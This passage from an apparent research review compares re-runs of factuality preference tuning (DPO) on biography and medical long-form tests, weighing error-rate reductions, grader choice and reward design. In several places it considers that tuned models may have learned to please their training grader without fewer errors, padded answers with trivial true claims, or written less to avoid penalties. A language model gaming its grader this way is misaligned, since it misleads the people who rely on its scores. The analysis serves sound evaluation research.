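Lin and colleagues had earlier re-run the original recipe in a pilot with Llama-2 7B, using biographies of 500 people for training and 183 for testing. DPO raised true claims per biography from 13.4 to 15.4 and lowered false ones from 21.8 to 20.7, so most of the small gain came from extra true claims. The tuned model's error rate was 58.4%, compared with 60.9% for the pretrained model with a few example biographies in its prompt.

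*EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) used factuality preference tuning as a baseline for a method that checks and corrects each sentence as the model writes it. Huaxiu Yao also co-wrote the original study, so this re-run is not fully independent.

The table shows these results on biographies alongside re-runs from three other studies. Most re-runs start from an existing chatbot, so the first two rows give the original results for tuning Llama-2-Chat.

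| Study | Model | Training prompts | Test | Grader | Error rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, preprint | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Biographies of well-known people | 59 well-known people | FActScore | 25.2% → 16.9% | 33% |
| Tian and colleagues, ICLR | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Biographies of well-known people | 125 well-known people | FActScore | 22.6% → 17.9% | 21% |
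| *Beyond Under-Alignment* | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Biographies of famous people | 44 famous people | FActScore | 17.9% → 12.7% | 29% |
| *Beyond Under-Alignment* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Biographies of famous people | 44 famous people | FActScore | 13.6% → 8.1% | 41% |
| Kang, Ni and Yao | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Biographies | 183 people, famous and obscure | FActScore | 63.2% → 54.6% | 14% |
| Lin and colleagues, pilot | Llama-2 7B | Biographies of 500 people | 183 people, famous and obscure | FActScore | 62.1% → 58.4% | 6% |
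| Gu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ANAH questions | 183 people, famous and obscure | FActScore | 69.7% → 62.0% | 11% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Real chatbot conversations | Biography | GPT-4.1 models | 76.2% → 66.9% | 12% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Real chatbot conversations | Biography | GPT-4.1 models | 81.9% → 73.4% | 10% |

Errors fell in every re-run, in both Llama and Qwen models, which is good evidence that the method works. The size of the reduction is much less certain. Other DPO results on long answers vary just as widely, from the 1–2% that Li and colleagues found with FActScore pairs to the 41% in Chen and colleagues' length-matched version.

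### Why the results differ

The reductions range from 21% to 41% on biographies of famous people, and from 6% to 14% on the Biography test, whose 183 people vary widely in fame.

Three of the studies tuned the same chatbot, Llama-2-7B-Chat, which makes it easier to see how the choice of test affects the error rate. Before tuning, the chatbot's error rate was 18% on the famous people in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, 23–25% on the well-known people in the original study and 63% in *EVER*. The instructions and the version of FActScore may also have differed, but the obscurity of the people in *EVER* probably explains most of the gap, since Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's accuracy fell similarly when it wrote about rarer people.

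In *EVER*, tuning lowered the chatbot's error rate by 8.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 8.3 points in the original preprint. The relative reduction was 14%, compared with 33% in the preprint, because the chatbot started with a far higher error rate. The model also has less knowledge about obscure people.

In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on its own answers cut errors by 29%. That is within the range of 21% to 33% that Tian and colleagues found when they trained Llama-2-Chat on answers written by Llama-1. Using another model's answers might have weakened the effect and so helped explain why existing chatbots gained less than the headline suggests, but using the chatbot's own answers made no obvious difference here. Gu and colleagues later found that the source of the answers can matter a great deal. On ANAH questions, their Mask-DPO method cut Llama-3.1-8B's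 errors by 56% with pairs of its own answers but by only 20% with pairs of another model's answers.

Differences in training prompts seem to explain little of the spread in reductions. Gu and colleagues trained on ANAH questions and Chen, Asai and colleagues on real conversations, so their training matched the biography test less closely. Their reductions of 10–12% still lie between the 6% and 14% from the two studies that trained on biographies and tested on the same 183 people.

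Kang, Ni and Yao found more than twice the reduction that Lin and colleagues did, and it is unclear why, since both teams tuned a Llama-2 7B model that started with an error rate of 62–63%. One team started from the released chatbot and the other from a base model that had first been trained to imitate biographies. They also used different versions of FActScore, with ChatGPT judging the claims in one and a Llama model in the other. Neither team gives a margin of error, so chance may also have contributed.

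Researchers' incentives can't account for the overall pattern. Those who use the recipe as a baseline have little reason to tune it carefully, because a weak baseline makes their own method look better. But Lin and colleagues, who adopted the recipe for their own method, got the smallest reduction, while *Beyond Under-Alignment*, which aimed to improve on the recipe, reported the largest.

Training on less data could still have lowered some of the other results. Chen, Asai and colleagues used only one length-matched pair per prompt, whereas the original study used every pair that could be formed from ten answers. They attribute DPO's modest gain to its fixed training data, in which the preferred answers still contain false claims that training keeps reinforcing even as the model changes.

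### A contradiction over retrieved documents

One variation of the recipe takes the preferred answers from a model with access to retrieved documents and the rejected ones from the same model without them. In Lin and colleagues' pilot, this made Llama-2 7B much less accurate. Gu and colleagues saw the same effect with Mask-DPO on ANAH questions, where the error rate rose from 50.8% to 60.6%.

In *EVER*, the same idea worked better than the original method. It cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's error rate from 63.2% to 49.8%, a relative reduction of 21%. When the preferred answers were also corrected sentence by sentence using the paper's method, the rate fell to 46.1%.

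The starting model is one possible reason, because a chatbot may respond differently from a base model. Another is shorter biographies. Kang, Ni and Yao report only the score for these models, so a model that stopped after a few safe claims would look the same as one that had corrected its mistakes. Lin and colleagues' result is easier to interpret because they report claim counts. In their version, false claims rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography while true claims fell slightly. Gu and colleagues' result supports theirs.

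### Two graders on the same test

Most of these re-runs used FActScore both to rank the training pairs and to score the test answers, so a model could have learned to score higher without making fewer errors. Gu and colleagues provide the best evidence on this problem because they scored answers to the same 177 ANAH questions with both FActScore and ANAH-v2, the sentence-level grader that ranked the training pairs for Mask-DPO. The table gives error rates, with relative reductions in brackets.

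| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ranked the training pairs | Error rate by ANAH-v2 | Error rate by FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 50.8% | 80.6% |
| Tian and colleagues' method | FActScore | 43.2% (15%) | 77.3% (4%) |
| Ordinary DPO | ANAH-v2 | 31.6% (38%) | 76.6% (5%) |
| Mask-DPO | ANAH-v2 | 22.5% (56%) | 74.4% (8%) |

Mask-DPO cut errors by 56% according to the grader used in training and by 8% according to FActScore. Most of the gain may still be real, because FActScore counts a claim as an error whenever it finds no support, and it may often fail to find support for claims about the events, places and things in ANAH. Even Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, had an error rate of 78% by this measure.

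FActScore counts true claims as errors when its source doesn't confirm them, which makes the relative improvement from tuning look smaller. For example, if 100 claims include 30 that are false, 20 that FActScore can confirm and 50 that are true but missing from its source, FActScore gives an error rate of 80%, while the real rate is 30%. If tuning replaces 15 of the false claims with ones that FActScore can confirm, the real rate halves to 15%, but FActScore's rate falls only to 65%, a relative reduction of about 19%.

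The published counts show that the two graders disagree about many claims. After Mask-DPO, the average answer had 4 sentences and about 24 claims, or six per sentence. ANAH-v2 rejected 0.9 sentences per answer, which would contain about 6 claims, while FActScore rejected 18.6 claims. Roughly 13 of the claims FActScore rejected must therefore have been in sentences that ANAH-v2 accepted, compared with about 7 before tuning. The counts fit two explanations, that the model learned to write true sentences that FActScore can't confirm or that it learned to write false ones that ANAH-v2 doesn't catch.

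Gu and colleagues reply that both graders rank the methods in the same order. They add that ordinary DPO on pairs ranked by ANAH-v2 beat the original recipe even on FActScore. If the models were mainly exploiting their training grader, the model trained on FActScore pairs should have done best on FActScore.

This is a fair argument that the gains are not wholly an artefact. But the lead on FActScore was less than one percentage point, and the model trained on FActScore pairs made more supported claims per answer, 7.5 compared with 5.7. Agreement on the order is also weak evidence of the size of the gain. Mask-DPO scores 24 points higher than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on ANAH-v2, but less than 4 points higher on FActScore. The tuned model probably made fewer errors on these questions, but these scores don't show how many fewer.

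Chen, Asai and colleagues kept training and test grading more separate, ranking their DPO pairs with VeriScore running on Qwen3-32B and scoring the test answers with models from OpenAI. Their reductions on Biography are close to the average for the studies that used FActScore for both jobs and tested on the same 183 people, so a shared grader doesn't seem to have greatly inflated those studies' results on this test. On WildHallucination, their other long-form test, errors fell by 16% for Qwen3-8B and 13% for Qwen3-4B.

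### What people have checked

If people checked a sample of the ANAH answers, they could show which grader was closer to the truth. Human checks of this kind are rare. In 2023, Tian and colleagues had people check answers from two versions of Llama-1. Later studies have mostly used people to check the tools instead of the tuned models:

- *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* compares its automatic factuality scores with human ratings on a sample of answers.
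- Kang, Ni and Yao examined 300 cases in which their checker had found too little evidence to judge a detail. In 65% of cases, the evidence didn't mention the detail at all, and in 11% the checker was wrong and the evidence did settle the matter.
- Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *OLAPH*, asked three doctors to compare GPT-4's answers to medical questions with answers by medical experts. The doctors' verdicts justified using GPT-4 to write reference answers, but they didn't cover the tuned models' output.

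The 2023 sample is therefore still the most direct human evidence that factuality preference tuning reduces errors in long answers, and it covers a model now several generations old.

### Medical questions after 2023

Fewer studies have followed up on the original 40% reduction in errors on medical questions than on the result for biographies. Two later studies of medical models isolate the effect of rewarding accuracy, but neither uses the original method.

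Jeong and colleagues trained models with seven billion parameters to answer patients' questions, such as what the antidepressant Lexapro does. Each question comes with a reference answer and two lists of statements, those that a good answer must include and those that would be nice to have. The model writes six answers to each question, and software scores them by the formula

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 W + \alpha_2 M + \alpha_3 (C - H).$$

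Here $W$ measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, and $M$ measures how similar the two are in meaning. $C$ is the percentage of must-have statements that the answer supports, and $H$ is the percentage of all listed statements that it contradicts. Answers that score above a threshold become the preferred ones for DPO, and the model then goes through the process again.

When the researchers set $\alpha_3$ to zero, accuracy no longer affected which answers the model learned to prefer. The table compares this setting with the full score, using $C - H$, which can range from −100 to 100, on 201 questions that the models had not trained on.

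| Model and stage | Accuracy ignored (α₃ = 0) | Accuracy rewarded (α₃ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral, after imitation | 33.5 | 38.2 |
| BioMistral, after one round of DPO | 33.3 | 81.2 |
| BioMistral, after two rounds | 33.3 | 86.5 |
| Self-BioRAG, after imitation | 63.2 | 73.1 |
| Self-BioRAG, after one round of DPO | 61.1 | 92.3 |
| Self-BioRAG, after two rounds | 62.3 | 94.5 |

Without the accuracy term, the models' answers still moved closer to the reference answers in wording and meaning, but their factuality score didn't improve. This is strong evidence that the gain came from rewarding accuracy and not from DPO in general. It also suggests that a model doesn't necessarily become more accurate when its answers look more like an expert's.

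The size of the gain is less trustworthy because the same measure ranked the training answers and scored the test answers. The paper's main results also list BioMistral at 51.1 after one round on this test set, well below the 81.2 in the table.

The share of contradicted statements may not measure false claims. An answer that leaves a statement out neither supports nor contradicts it, so $C$ and $H$ should often add up to much less than 100. In all 50 results that Jeong and colleagues publish for this measure, they add up to between 97 and 108, so the software may have counted missing statements as contradicted. If it did, the table mostly shows that the models learned to cover more of the listed facts, which is valuable but different from making fewer errors.

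Jeong and colleagues also scored the models with FActScore, which they did not use in training. The score fell after the imitation step and then rose over successive rounds of DPO. This is evidence of a real gain in accuracy, although they did not repeat the test without the accuracy term.

*Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidence from Lin and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model to a medical model with 235 billion parameters, though this one was trained with online reinforcement learning instead of DPO. During training, software extracts the claims from each answer, searches medical sources and labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain.

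The team found two problems with simply subtracting a penalty for the share of bad claims. A model can dilute its errors with trivial true statements, or it can write less. To counter dilution, the software merges claims that mean the same thing and gives more weight to those central to the answer. To discourage excessive caution, the penalty depends on how good the answer is otherwise:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda(R_{\text{task}}) \cdot R_{\text{fact}}$$

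$R_{\text{task}}$ rates the answer's medical quality from 0 to 1, and $R_{\text{fact}}$ is the penalty for bad claims, from 0 for none down to −1. The weight $\lambda$ is close to 0 when the quality score is below 0.75, 0.5 when it is 0.85, and close to 1 when it is above 0.95. The model therefore first learns to give good medical answers, and the full penalty for errors applies only later.

The table compares the finished model with a version trained without the factuality penalty. HealthBench is a broad test of the quality of medical answers.

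| Version | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the factuality penalty | 4.68% | 3.64% | 66.2 |
| With the factuality penalty | 2.45% | 2.07% | 65.1 |

Refuted and uncertain claims together fell from 8.3% to 4.5%, a relative reduction of 46%, while the HealthBench score dropped by about one point. Part of that difference comes from errors the penalty prevented. In a separate experiment, training for medical quality alone made hallucinations more common, apparently because the model kept adding detail. A fixed penalty stopped this but made the answers much worse, while the adjustable penalty preserved most of their quality.

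The grader was again a variant of the one used in training, but it used a stronger model to extract the claims and ran fresh searches instead of relying on stored results. Dou and colleagues also don't compare the number of claims per answer in the two versions. The small drop on HealthBench suggests, though only indirectly, that the model didn't discard much useful content.

They also probed whether the model's false claims matched what it appeared to believe internally. After training with the penalty, the share of refuted claims that matched rose to 44.9%, so a larger share of the remaining errors reflected mistaken beliefs and a smaller share contradicted something the model had right. The team concludes that the training kept the model within its existing knowledge and did not add to it. This is consistent with tuning helping a model use what it knows, but also with tuning making it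 leave more out, since a model can stop contradicting its own knowledge either by correcting a claim or by omitting it.
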